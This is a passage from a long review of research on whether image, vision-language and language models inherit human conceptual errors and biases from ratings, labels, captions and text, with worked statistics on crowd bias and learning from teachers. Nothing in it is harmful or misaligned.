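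A faithful model of impressions reproduces the raters' error by design, so researchers don't need a scrambled control to show where the error came from. Whether the model does harm depends on how people interpret its output. The prediction "People will find this face untrustworthy" may be true, and a film-maker casting a villain could use it. But a bank that takes the same score to mean that an applicant is dishonest repeats the raters' mistake. Peterson and colleagues warn that their data and models could "perpetuate the biases they measure". Their raters were mostly white Americans, and the program that generated the faces produced too few Black faces.

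Automated prediction can also add its own problem. Keles, Lin and Adolphs (2021), in *A Cautionary Note on Predicting Social Judgments from Faces*, fitted models of 14 attributes to ratings of 183 white faces, then tested them on other datasets with different raters. The models used facial features from a network trained only to identify people. Their predictions correlated 0.55 with people's ratings on average. But the model for "feminine" also predicted how competent, aggressive and criminal people thought a face looked. On one dataset, the model for "trustworthy" predicted ratings of "feminine" and "criminal" better than ratings of "trustworthy".

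A company that buys a trustworthiness score may therefore get something closer to a femininity score. The overlap starts with the raters, whose impressions of different traits are correlated, but it isn't apparent from the score's name. Keles and colleagues recommend checking a model against other, correlated judgments before deciding what it predicts. They also stress that they predicted only what viewers would think of the people in the photographs, not what those people are like.

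### Fear of spiders

Knights cites *SpiderNets* (Pegler, Steyrl and colleagues, 2025) as a case where researchers gave networks a human bias, an aversion to spiders. The study trained four networks to predict how much fear a picture would cause. The data came from 148 adults with a fear of spiders, who rated 313 pictures from 0 to 100. The pictures included real, drawn and artificial spiders, and some scenes with only cobwebs.

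The researchers divided the raters into two groups of 74. The networks were trained on one group's average ratings and tested on predicting the other group's averages for new pictures. This split is useful for studying shared biases because one group's quirks don't help predict the other group's ratings. The best single network missed by 9.78 points on average. Judging from the spread of the ratings, guessing the same middle value for every picture would miss by about 15. The network explained 61 per cent of the variation between pictures, out of a possible maximum of about 97 per cent.

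The transformer-based networks needed few pictures. They made half of their total improvement within the first 45 to 59 pictures and were close to their best by about 250. The researchers also found that the parts of a picture that raised the predicted fear most were mainly the spiders.

The network outputs an estimate of people's fear, and nothing in the study suggests that it avoids spiders, so it is a stretch to call this an aversion. The ratings aren't mistaken either, since someone who reports a fear of 80 at a drawing of a spider may be reporting it correctly. Reading the number as a measure of danger would be an error, because the drawing is harmless. Pegler and colleagues did not measure danger and didn't need to. They want to help therapists choose pictures for exposure therapy, in which patients face what they fear in gradual steps, and a therapist needs to know how frightening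 a picture is to the patient.

### Similarity judgments about social scenes

*Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (Garcia and Isik, 2025) used the odd-one-out task instead of the ratings used in the studies of faces and spiders, so its training data are closer to AligNet's. Garcia and Isik showed 245 people sets of three short clips, each of two people interacting, and asked them to pick the odd one out, focusing on what the people in the clips were doing. This gave 49,484 judgments about 250 clips. They then adjusted less than 2 per cent of the weights in several video networks to fit the judgments.

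On clips that the networks had not trained on, tuning brought them much closer to human judgments. One version of V-JEPA 2.1, a network from Meta that learns by predicting missing parts of videos, went from explaining 5.8 per cent of the variation in people's similarity judgments to 16.5 per cent, against a noise ceiling of 21.3 per cent. In a task with moving geometric shapes instead of people, a simple classifier fitted to the network's embeddings classified the shapes' interactions correctly 81 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent before tuning.

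As a control, Garcia and Isik trained the network on similarities that a language model had computed from captions of the same clips. This network explained only 12.3 per cent of the variation, so the human judgments seem to contain something that the captions lack. Unlike scrambling, this control used captions that were correctly matched to the clips and written by people, so both versions of the network could have learned the same human mistake.

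Tuning also made it easier to predict, from the embeddings, viewers' ratings of how positive, energetic or dominant the people in a clip were. These ratings are impressions, like the face ratings. If viewers tend to see the taller person as dominant regardless of who is in charge, a network could predict their ratings better by also treating height as a sign of dominance.

The researchers caution that "models that reflect human perception may also inherit human biases", but they did not test for any particular bias. All of their participants came through an American university's recruitment platform, with an average age of 19.5, and the researchers call for broader studies that check for bias. A test could use clips that viewers often misread, such as friends boxing for fun who look as if they are fighting. The people in the clip could say what they were really doing, and their account would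 serve as the external criterion. Researchers could then check whether tuning made the network more likely to treat the clip as a fight.

### A test for category mistakes

Here is how the main studies compare with the list:

| Study | Human answers wrong by an external criterion? | Before and after? | Scrambled control? | More human data, larger effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and Gobet | Not measured | Yes | No, but they masked task content | Yes, for fit to choices |
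| Knights | No | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
| Peterson and colleagues | For trustworthiness, according to other studies | No | No | Yes, for fit to ratings |
| Pegler and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes, for fit to ratings |
| Garcia and Isik | Not measured | Yes | No, captions instead | Not tested for any bias |

No published study appears to have trained a model on human similarity judgments and then tested it for a known category mistake. Born and colleagues scored their context-sensitive model only on how often it predicted people's choices. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* measured agreement and accuracy, not known mistakes. The experiment would not be hard to run, since most of the data and methods already exist.

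The first step is to confirm that people are mistaken. The THINGS participants were not told what criterion to use, so researchers should ask a second group which two of three organisms share the most recent ancestor. If this group also puts mushrooms with ferns, the error is real. If it answers correctly, the THINGS answers only reflect a different criterion. A model trained on those answers would still be unsuitable for biology, but it wouldn't have learned a false belief.

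The test needs conflict triplets, such as mushroom, fern and dog, where the usual human answer is wrong by lineage, and agreement triplets, such as oak, fern and dog, where it is right. A conflict triplet has two wrong answers, but only choosing the dog as the odd one out is the human mistake. Counting both would mix this mistake with ordinary confusion. The pictures should show species that don't appear in the training data, including some fungi that look nothing like plants, so that a plant-like appearance can't explain every error.

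Researchers would then train three copies of one network with AligNet's method. The first would learn from the real human answers. The second would learn from answers in which the organisms had swapped places, so that what people said about mushrooms might now apply to horses. (Replacing every answer with a random one would be a worse control, because it would leave nothing consistent to learn.) The third copy would learn from the human answers after someone had corrected those that put fungi with plants. These results are invented, but they show what error transfer would look like:

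| Network | Rejects the dog on conflict triplets | Wrong on agreement triplets |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 45% | 20% |
| Trained on human answers | 70% | 8% |
| Trained on scrambled answers | 48% | 22% |
| Trained on corrected answers | 30% | 8% |

Here, training on human answers makes the human mistake 22 points more common than training on scrambled ones. The network also improves on the agreement triplets, so the training hasn't simply damaged it. Developers could use the corrected copy to find out whether they can remove one mistake and keep the rest of what people know.

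If all four networks rejected the dog equally often, the mistake would have to come from the pictures or from the networks' earlier training. Repeating the experiment with networks that had different earlier training would help to separate these two causes, much as *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) does for cognitive biases in language models.

To vary the amount of human data, the researchers could fit the teacher to nested subsets of the 4.7 million THINGS answers, starting with a sixteenth of them, and keep the number of triplets the teacher generates the same. The answers probably contain few direct examples of the mistake. There are 1.06 billion possible triplets, so a particular one, such as mushroom, fern and dog, has less than a 1 in 200 chance of appearing if the triplets are drawn at random. Any particular pair of objects appears in only about eight answers,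 usually with an unrelated third object, such as a chair. The network would have to learn the mistake indirectly, for instance from people grouping a mushroom with various plants more reliably than with various animals.

This makes some mistakes more likely to carry over than others. Answers to random triplets mostly reflect broad categories, as Muttenthaler and colleagues note, so thousands of answers could contribute to the mistake about fungi. Crocodiles are more closely related to birds than to lizards, but few random triplets would show how people group these animals. The experiment should include mistakes of both kinds. If only the mistake about fungi grew with the amount of human data, developers who train on random triplets would know to check for mistakes about broad categories first.

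## Human errors that arrive through text, labels and ratings

A model can acquire people's conceptual errors even if its developers never try to match it to human concepts. People wrote the text and captions it learned from and named the objects in its training pictures. They also rated the answers of many chatbots. A network might therefore group mushrooms with plants before its developers train it on any odd-one-out answers from people.

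### Associations in text

The simplest case is a word embedding, which depends only on which words occur near each other. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) examined GloVe, an embedding learned from web text, for associations that psychologists had measured in people with the Implicit Association Test. The test times people as they sort words. People sort faster when flowers go with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than when the pairing is reversed.

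An embedding has no reaction times, so the researchers used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Let A be a set of pleasant words and B a set of unpleasant ones. *The Moral Choice Machine* gives the association of a single word w as:

s(w,A,B) = average cos(w,a) − average cos(w,b)

If "tulip" has an average similarity of 0.4 to the pleasant words and 0.1 to the unpleasant ones, it scores 0.3. The test then adds up the scores of all the flowers, X, and subtracts those of all the insects, Y:

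s(X,Y,A,B) = Σ s(x,A,B) − Σ s(y,A,B)

Suppose two flower words score 0.3 and 0.2 and two insect words score −0.2 and 0. The statistic is the flower total minus the insect total, 0.5 − (−0.2) = 0.7. A permutation test checks whether chance could produce this result by dividing the same four words into two equal groups in every possible way and recalculating the statistic each time. The real division gives the highest of the six values, which would happen by chance one time in six, so a serious test needs more words. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (2019) applies the same test to whole sentences.

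GloVe reproduced many human associations, but only some of them can be conceptual errors. Caliskan and colleagues describe the association of flowers with pleasantness and insects with unpleasantness as morally neutral, and no external standard determines how pleasant an insect is. Other associations, such as those between first names and genders, are accurate. Associations involving race and gender can also be prejudiced. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) cites a well-known example in which an embedding relates "man" to "computer programmer" in the same way as "woman" to "homemaker". This misrepresents what the words mean, even if it partly reflects who held which jobs.

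The source is clearly human in this case, because GloVe learned only from text. It is harder to tell what in the text was responsible, since writers report facts as well as express their own prejudices.

### Faces and captions

CLIP learned from pictures paired with text, so it could pick up associations between faces and words. Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024) measured these associations in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, using 18,000 computer-generated pictures of faces. They started from 100 faces, made six versions of each (three races and two genders), and varied the age, smile, lighting and pose of every version. For each picture, they took CLIP's similarity score for a phrase such as "a photo of a friendly person" and subtracted its score for "a photo of a person".

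The age, gender and race of a face all affected CLIP's associations, which resembled people's social judgments. Black women's faces produced extreme values across ages and expressions. But smiling had a larger effect than age, and lighting had about as large an effect as age. A study of ordinary photographs could therefore mistake the effect of smiling for an effect of race if people of one race happened to smile more in the pictures.

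Hausladen and colleagues count any departure from a neutral standard as bias, whether or not it matches real frequencies, so a bias in their sense need not be a conceptual error. The faces don't belong to real people, so no record of behaviour could show whether "friendly" was right. But the studies of trustworthiness described earlier give little reason to trust such impressions. CLIP could hardly have linked "friendly" to a face without text that people wrote. The researchers did not vary that text, so they can't show which captions were responsible or whether those captions were mistaken.

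### False beliefs and famous puzzles

TruthfulQA, published by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans in 2021, tests whether language models repeat people's false beliefs. Its 817 questions touch on popular misconceptions, such as what happens to someone who eats watermelon seeds. The best model at the time, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58 per cent of the questions, compared with 94 per cent for people, and larger models tended to do worse. When the researchers changed a few words so that no misconception applied, larger models did better, so they evidently did not lack general knowledge. They had become better at predicting what people write, including their misconceptions.

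The score of 58 per cent exaggerates how often GPT-3 repeated misconceptions, because the researchers chose many of the questions after seeing it fail on them. A high score from a new model would also be hard to interpret, because the questions and answers have been public for five years and the model may have learned them.

Tests of the conjunction fallacy have the same weakness. In the best-known version, people read about a woman who campaigned for social justice as a student, and judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. She sounds like a typical feminist, but every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, so the first can't be more likely than the second. Psychology textbooks contain both the mistake and its correction, so if a model was trained on them, its answer to the original puzzle doesn't show whether it judges by typicality. New descriptions of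 different people and jobs would be a fairer test.

Models also lack some human patterns one might expect them to learn from text. If a computer program has produced 2, 16 and 4, people expect more powers of two, not any even numbers. There are 50 even numbers up to 100 but only 7 powers of two, so if the program picks at random from its category, these three numbers are (50/7)³, or about 364, times more likely under the narrower rule. Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, found no strong sign of this preference in five models that answered yes or no about further numbers. When the prompt listed the properties of each number, GPT-4o matched people's answers almost perfectly. The human preference is good reasoning, not an error, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model trained on human text will generalise from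 examples as people do.

### Wrong labels in ImageNet

People label pictures by the kind of thing they show, so a wrong label can teach an AI a category mistake directly. ImageNet-1k, the version of ImageNet that researchers use most, has 1,000 classes, 269 of which are wild animals. Its creators took pictures from Google Image Search and asked members of the public to check them, without consulting wildlife experts. Mistakes could come from both the photographer who described a picture and the person who checked it.

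Luccioni and Rolnick (2022), in *Bugs in the Data*, recruited 20 experts to check all 13,450 wild animal pictures in the validation set, which researchers use to score models. Each expert had at least graduate-level education in the relevant field. For example, two postdoctoral researchers in primate biology and a zookeeper checked the primates. For most groups of animals, two or three experts worked independently and the majority decided. Ties kept the original label.

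By this count, 12.3 per cent of the pictures had the wrong label. The rate was 7 per cent for birds and 27 per cent for reptiles. In 16 classes at least half of the pictures were wrong, and in five of those at least 90 per cent were. Some of the worst cases have simple explanations:

| Class | Wrong | What many of the wrong pictures showed | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-footed ferret | 98% | Pet ferrets | The wild species is rare and nocturnal |
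| Kit fox | 92% | Young foxes of other species | "Kit" also means a young fox |
| Goldfinch (*Carduelis carduelis*) | 90% | American goldfinches | Two species share a name |
| Centipede | 60% | Millipedes and furry caterpillars | Labellers knew little about these animals |
| Leaf beetle | 52% | Other beetles sitting on leaves | Labellers took the name literally |
| Crane | 22% | Herons and egrets | The birds look alike |

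The centipede mistake is the closest match to the mushroom example. People seem to have grouped long animals with many legs by appearance, although a centipede is about as closely related to a caterpillar as a human is to a fish. The kit fox mistake comes more from misunderstanding a word than from a false idea about foxes. Both mistakes are systematic, so collecting more labels from the same kind of people would not remove them.

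Some ImageNet classes were flawed before anyone labelled a picture. The experts found that 11.9 per cent of classes overlapped with another class. For example, ImageNet has separate classes for meerkats and mongooses, although a meerkat is a kind of mongoose. Another 11.5 per cent had no clear definition. One expert pointed out that British speakers may call katydids "bush-crickets", but personally thinks of crickets as a narrower family that excludes katydids. Whether "cricket" is the wrong label for a katydid therefore depends on the naming convention.

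A network can learn a narrow concept even from correct labels. Every picture in the "jay" class shows a jay, but 62 per cent show the blue jay, one of 49 species and a common bird in the United States. A network trained on these pictures could learn an American's idea of a typical jay and then fail to recognise green jays from another region.

Luccioni and Rolnick did not train a model, and they checked only the validation pictures, which they treat as representative of the rest. If the training pictures have similar faults, a model trained on them will almost unavoidably learn those faults. A network that has seen mostly pet ferrets labelled "black-footed ferret" will learn to call a pet ferret by that name. Models can also exaggerate patterns in their training data. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* cites earlier work in which image models showed more gender bias than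 the labelled data they had learned from.

ImageNet's scoring counts the labellers' mistakes as correct answers, so a classifier that always named the right animal would lose marks on about 1,650 of the 50,000 pictures in the validation set, or 3.3 per cent. When researchers compare a model's likeness to people with its ImageNet accuracy, the accuracy score therefore partly measures agreement with those mistakes.

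### Whether tuning adds biases or reveals them

In pretraining, a chatbot learns to predict a large amount of text. It then learns from example answers, many written by people, in a stage called instruction tuning, and often from human ratings after that. Earlier studies found stronger cognitive biases in models after instruction tuning than before. The people who wrote the examples may have passed on their own biases, or the biases may have come from pretraining and tuning only made them visible.

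*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* separates these possibilities by swapping the tuning data. The researchers took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, which came with different sets of instructions, Tulu-2 and Flan. They tuned each model on each set three times, with different random settings. Models tuned on the same instructions should have similar biases if the biases come from the instructions, while versions of the same pretrained model should have similar biases if they come from pretraining.

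They scored each model on 32 biases by asking questions in two versions. For anchoring, the neutral version asked what share of a budget to allocate. The other version first asked whether the model intended to allocate more than 74 per cent, which tends to pull people's answers towards that number. The difference between the two answers gave a score from −1 to 1. A positive score meant that the model's answer shifted in the same direction as people's answers usually do.

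The models' scores grouped by pretraining much more than by instructions. The silhouette score measures this grouping, and is close to 1 when groups are tight and far apart and close to 0 when they overlap. It was 0.104 for grouping by pretrained model, 0.028 for grouping by instructions, and 0.014 for random grouping. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned. A score of 0.104 is still low, so even the pretraining groups overlapped a good deal.

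Tuning still has a substantial effect on bias. Belief bias is the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. On invalid arguments, OLMo's score for this bias rose from 0.00 before its original tuning to 0.53 after it, and T5's rose from 0.03 to 0.39. The experiment suggests that the pretrained model influences which biases appear more than the choice of instructions does, but many of them appear only after some tuning. The researchers attribute this to a "latent" bias from pretraining, which they infer from the results and do not measure directly.

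The experiment also doesn't show that the biases come from human text. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture, size and training data, and any of these could explain why their scores differ. Some of the scores aren't human-like either. On valid arguments, OLMo's score fell to −0.32 after tuning, the opposite of the human bias, while T5's rose to 0.50.

The experiment also leaves out human preference ratings, since the researchers swapped only instructions. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat some biases, including a tendency to choose the first option, as products of training on human feedback. GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5 chose the first option 77 to 79 per cent of the time, when chance would give 36.8 per cent. But the study did not compare these models with copies that had received no human feedback, so it can't show that feedback was the cause. It also did not compare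 the models' choices with people's, and a model could favour the first option for reasons unrelated to human judgment.

Instructions meant to reduce bias made the three models' choices much less dependent on position, but slightly lowered their accuracy on problems such as anchoring. The term "cognitive bias" probably covers several different faults in these models, and finding a human source for one would tell us little about the others.

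### Illusions or captions?

Visual illusions are convenient for testing whether a model makes human errors, because the human mistake is well known and a ruler can show that it is a mistake. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look different in size because large circles surround one and small circles surround the other. But a model that answers as people do may only be repeating what it has read, since the internet is full of illusions with captions that explain them.

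*The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini, the leading models of the time, on pictures that resemble famous illusions but contain no trick. In one, the circles look different because they are different. Another shows an ordinary duck drawn like the duck-rabbit. The models reported illusions in most of these pictures, and in nearly all of them when the question began by calling the picture a visual illusion.

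Newer models have made the same mistake. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, altered 27 classic illusions so that the correct answer changed, for instance by making the equal circles unequal. They asked whether the two things were the same and whether they were different, and counted a model as correct only if it answered both questions correctly. GPT-5 scored 91.7 per cent on the originals and 4.5 per cent on the altered versions.

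To allow for the possibility that the differences were hard to see, they also removed the parts that cause the illusion, such as the surrounding circles. GPT-5's accuracy then fell from 96.6 to 52.2 per cent when the correct answer changed. The researchers divided the fall on illusions by the fall on these controls:

R = (91.72 − 4.45) / (96.55 − 52.24) = 1.97

The researchers interpret a value well above 1 as a sign that memory overrides what is in the picture. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1.01, which they attribute to competition between memory and vision, and a small Qwen model scored 0.13, which they attribute to weak vision. These explanations are plausible but uncertain, because accuracy on the control pictures generally fell as the researchers made the alteration stronger. A larger difference should be easier to see, so the controls may themselves be flawed.

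Telling GPT-5 to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully raised its accuracy on altered size illusions by 64 percentage points but lowered it on the originals by 84. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model can see the differences once the prompt suppresses its memory. But the result would be much the same if the model had only switched from answering "same" to "different" on most pictures.

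GPT-5's mistake also differs from the human one. People see the equal circles in the original figure as unequal. GPT-5 correctly says that those circles are equal, but it says the same about an altered figure whose circles are plainly unequal. If its answers come from captions, it has learned a correct human statement and applied it to a picture where it is false, so no human error would have carried over.

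Wang and Wang (2026), in *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, found the same tendency in Gemini Flash models and suggested a cause. Nearly all online pictures that look like illusions are real illusions, so a model may learn to treat anything resembling an illusion as one. In some trials, the model drew a straight line beside a visibly curved one and still reported that the curved line was straight. This is consistent with their explanation, but they did not test it by changing the training data.

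Other evidence suggests that pictures also play a part. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, drew 300 new pictures of 25 illusions and tested two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. Each illusion had a version with the misleading parts reversed, so that the other line should look longer, and a control version without those parts. For questions with two sides, Watanabe took all the answers that named a side and calculated the share that named the side people would:

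D = illusion side / (illusion side + other side)

A model that always answers "top" scores 0.5, because reversing the figure moves the illusion to the other side. Sonnet, with reasoning on, scored 0.85 when it was told that the two sides were equal and then asked which one looked larger. Its answers therefore depended on the details of each picture, not only on the type of figure. Across both kinds of question, the picture measurably affected Sonnet's answers for 16 of the 25 illusions.

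For five figures, however, at least one of the models also gave the illusion answer for the control pictures. For example, both models reported a triangle in a version of the Kanizsa figure whose corner pieces faced outwards and so outlined no triangle. Ullman had found the same kind of error in models two years older.

Whether these answers are errors also depends on how the question is worded. Sonnet gave the illusion answer less than 1 per cent of the time when Watanabe asked about the physical fact. When asked how the picture *looks*, it usually gave the answer that people would, which is a correct report of human perception. Watanabe's data can't show whether the models share something with human vision or have learned how people describe such pictures.

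Illusion-like responses can also arise without any description to copy. *Illusions in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which classifiers trained only to recognise objects in ordinary photographs responded to some illusions roughly as people do. This may be because brains and networks both exaggerate edges and contrasts to get more information from limited input. If so, the shared error would come from the task, as with the depth networks. In another study the paper describes, networks trained on people's reports of illusions copied the illusions and sometimes exaggerated them.

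### Which errors have a human source

The evidence that an error came from humans is strongest where the model could have learned it only from human data. This is true of GloVe's associations, networks trained on reports of illusions, and classifiers trained on wrong labels, although the ImageNet audit measured only the labels and not their effect. TruthfulQA's reworded questions give strong indirect evidence that models learn popular misconceptions from people. Captions are the likely source of CLIP's social judgments. The evidence points to pretraining as the source of chatbots' cognitive biases, but not specifically to human mistakes in the text, and the effect of preference ratings is still unknown.

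Illusions in vision-language models remain unexplained, but the two-copy experiment would work here too. Researchers could train one copy on ordinary data and another on the same data without captions or articles about illusions, then test both on original and altered figures. If only the first copy classified unequal circles as equal, the text would be the source of the error. If both copies classified equal circles as unequal, as people do, the cause would more likely lie in the pictures or in how the network processes them.

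## When human judgments make a model more accurate and when less

A model trained on human judgments can pick up people's mistakes and still become more accurate overall, because those judgments also reflect what people know. Whether its accuracy improves depends largely on how good the model already was.

### More raters remove noise but not bias

Suppose people estimate the distance to a lamp post in metres. Each answer is the true distance, plus a shared bias *b* that everyone has, plus individual noise that averages zero and has variance *s*. The mean of *n* answers then has an expected squared error of:

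b² + s/n

With b = 1 and s = 9, one person's expected squared error is 10. It falls to 2 for the average of nine people and to 1.01 for the average of 900, but adding more people never brings it below 1.

The average still beats a typical member of the group, however biased the group is. According to *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014), earlier definitions of crowd wisdom mostly compared the crowd with its average member. By that standard, the 900 people are very wise. But if they estimate the average's likely error from how much their answers differ, they will get about 0.1 metres, when the actual error is about a metre.

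On questions with fixed answers, a majority vote can make a shared error more common, as it did with the mushroom triplet. If each person has a 60 per cent chance of calling a mushroom a plant, the majority of 101 people will make that mistake about 98 per cent of the time.

Real judges often share only part of their bias. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent judges a panel of *k* is worth, for the purpose of removing bias, when the biases of any two members correlate at ρ:

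k_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Twelve evaluators whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 are only as informative as 1.1 independent evaluators (12 / 10.9). Averaging still reduces their noise to 29 per cent of one evaluator's, so the panel looks much more reliable than it is.

Replacing people with AI judges doesn't avoid this problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the errors of nine language models had an average correlation of 0.39, so together they provided only as much evidence as 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1 per cent), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten AI judges provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent judges, even when their vote was unanimous. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

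### Combining people's answers with a model's

Developers who train a model partly on human answers are in effect combining two sources. In the simplest case, the model's own estimate has no bias, its error has variance *v*, and that error is unrelated to people's. If the developers give the human average a weight of *w* and the model's estimate a weight of 1 − w, the combination has an expected squared error of:

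w²(b² + s/n) + (1 − w)²v

The error is lowest when:

w = v / (v + b² + s/n)

The less accurate the model, the more weight human judgments should get. The table uses the average judgment of nine people from the lamp post example. That average has an error of 2 on its own.

| Model's error alone | Best weight on people | Error at the best weight | Error if the weight stays at 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
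| 4 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.92 |

In the first row, the combination is better than either source alone. In the last row, people's answers are the same and the model has improved, but the developers have kept the old weight, so the combination is almost four times worse than the model alone. At a weight of 2/3, people's answers help when the model's error is above 1 and do harm when it is below 1.

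With the right weight, human answers never increase the error in this example, although they add little to a good model. But the developers can't calculate that weight from the answers alone. They can estimate the noise from how much people differ, but not a bias that everyone shares, because it doesn't affect those differences. Suppose they assume that *b* is 0 and the model's error is 0.25. With nine people, they would give the human average a weight of 0.2, and the combined error would be 0.24, slightly better than the model alone. With 900 people, they would give it a weight of 0.96, and the error would rise to 0.93. The extra answers make the result worse because they make the developers more confident in a biased average.

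These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that people have the same bias on every item and the model has none. A model that learned from human text or labels may already share the bias. If it does, no weighting of the human and model judgments reduces it, and the agreement between them looks like confirmation.

Training a network is also more complicated than averaging two numbers. Still, the methods that fit a network to similarity judgments penalize moving away from the original network, and this penalty works somewhat like this weight. A weaker penalty gives human judgments more influence. Developers who keep the same penalty for a much better network could repeat the mistake in the last row of the table.

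### Learning quickly from a teacher who is wrong

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, asked how many answers a model needs from a teacher when the two judge similarity differently.

In their setup, Alice sees a new object that Bob can't see. She answers yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it is more like a horse than like a chair, and Bob uses her answers to work out where the object belongs in his own embedding. If the two disagree on a share *e* of such triplets, each answer has a probability *e* of misleading him. Mathematically, this is the same as sending a message over a faulty line that flips some of the bits. Information theory gives the useful content of each answer as 1 − H(e) bits, where H is the binary entropy:

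H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

Bob therefore needs about 1 / (1 − H(e)) times as many answers as he would from a teacher who judged similarity exactly as he does:

| Share of triplets on which they disagree | Answers needed, compared with full agreement |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 times |
| 0.3 | 8.4 times |
| 0.5 | No number is enough |
| 0.7 | 8.4 times |
| 0.9 | 1.9 times |

The second half of the table mirrors the first because, if Bob knows he disagrees with Alice on 90 per cent of triplets, he can reverse every answer and be misled by only 10 per cent. Sucholutsky and Griffiths therefore predicted a U-shaped relationship, in which models very similar to people or very different from them learn new categories well from few examples, and those in between learn poorly.

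They tested this on 491 image networks that had learned from ImageNet. Each network's likeness to people came from more than 425,000 similarity judgments by 1,200 participants. The networks then had to learn the categories of CIFAR-100 from between 1 and 80 examples each. The networks most like people did best, and those least like people did better than those in the middle. Accuracy on three harder versions of ImageNet followed the same pattern. These are averages for five networks in each group:

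| Test pictures | Most like people | Middle | Least like people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs that models tend to misclassify | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

Likeness to people still predicted these abilities after the researchers controlled for ordinary ImageNet accuracy. How far a model's likeness to people was from the average, in either direction, explained about 20 per cent of the variation in how well models learned from one example. The effect was smaller for pictures of clothing and even smaller for handwritten digits, which look least like the pictures people had judged.

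The theorem seems unlikely to explain why the least human-like networks did well. A network whose similarity judgments were unrelated to people's would agree with them on about half of the triplets, which is the theorem's worst case. To benefit from reversing the answers, a network would have to judge similarity in roughly the opposite way to people, and it is hard to see how ImageNet training would produce that. A simpler explanation is that some types of network learn well for reasons unrelated to how human-like they are. For example, all of the BEiT networks had very low likeness to people but learned well from few examples.

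The theorem also assumes that disagreements are scattered at random. If a model and its teacher disagree only about fungi, the model can learn new animals quickly and still learn new fungi badly, whatever the average value of *e*.

A larger gap for accuracy is that *e* measures disagreement with the teacher, whether or not the teacher is right. Sucholutsky and Griffiths imagine a sixteenth-century alchemist meeting a modern chemist. The alchemist would learn little from the chemist's demonstrations because the two understand materials so differently. A second alchemist, however, would quickly learn the first one's mistaken method for turning lead into gold. Under the theorem, the second alchemist is the better learner, because the theorem only concerns how fast a learner acquires the teacher's view.

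Suppose people are right on 90 per cent of triplets by some external criterion. A model that learns their view perfectly will also be right on 90 per cent, however few examples it needed. If the model was already right on 95 per cent, this training will make it less accurate, and learning faster will only make that happen sooner.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths assume that people designed the task or can at least solve it easily, and they name protein folding and drug design as areas where human representations may not help.

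*Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching* (Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports a later experiment in which a machine teacher and a student each saw the same items on a grid, sometimes in different arrangements. The teacher revealed one labelled example of each class, and the student had to label the rest. A simulated student gave each item the label of the nearest example, which works well only if the teacher's grid resembles the student's. The researchers varied the teacher's accuracy separately by making some of its labels wrong.

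In tests with 480 human students, an error-free teacher with an alignment of only 0.3 with the students did about as well as one that mislabelled 40 per cent of items but had an alignment of 0.8. An inaccurate teacher can thus be more useful than an accurate one whose examples the student misreads. However, the teacher's errors came from corrupted labels, not from a misconception the student shared. A shared misconception, such as one alchemist might teach another, is a harder case because the student has no reason to doubt it.

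### Which human judgments help other tasks

"Human similarity judgments" covers very different kinds of data, and some have helped models on tasks where others did harm. Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, trained several image networks on NIGHTS, a set of 20,000 triplets of computer-generated pictures. The pictures in a triplet show roughly the same content but differ in pose, layout, shape, colour or number of objects. People chose which of two pictures was more like the third, and the dataset contains only triplets on which all six to ten raters agreed. (That rule would keep any bias that all of the raters shared.)

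Training on NIGHTS improved counting in 35 of 36 comparisons, estimates of depth in 27 of 36, and dividing a picture into its parts in 16 of 20. When CLIP searched shop photographs for the item of clothing in a customer's snapshot, its first choice was right 8.6 per cent of the time after training, up from 4.6 per cent. But the networks mostly got worse at classifying natural photographs. Sundaram and colleagues suggest this is because pictures that look alike to people can belong to different categories. A fungus that looks like a plant would be an example.

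To find out whether any triplets would have done as well, they repeated the training with 13,900 triplets from each of several sources. They then tested counting and the clothing search:

| Training triplets | What people or labels compared | Effect on counting and search |
|---|---|---|
| NIGHTS | Pose, layout, colour and number | Largest improvement |
| THINGS | Kinds of object | Worse overall |
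| BAPPS | Blur, colour shifts and other distortions | Little change |
| ImageNet | Two pictures from one category and one from another | Little change |

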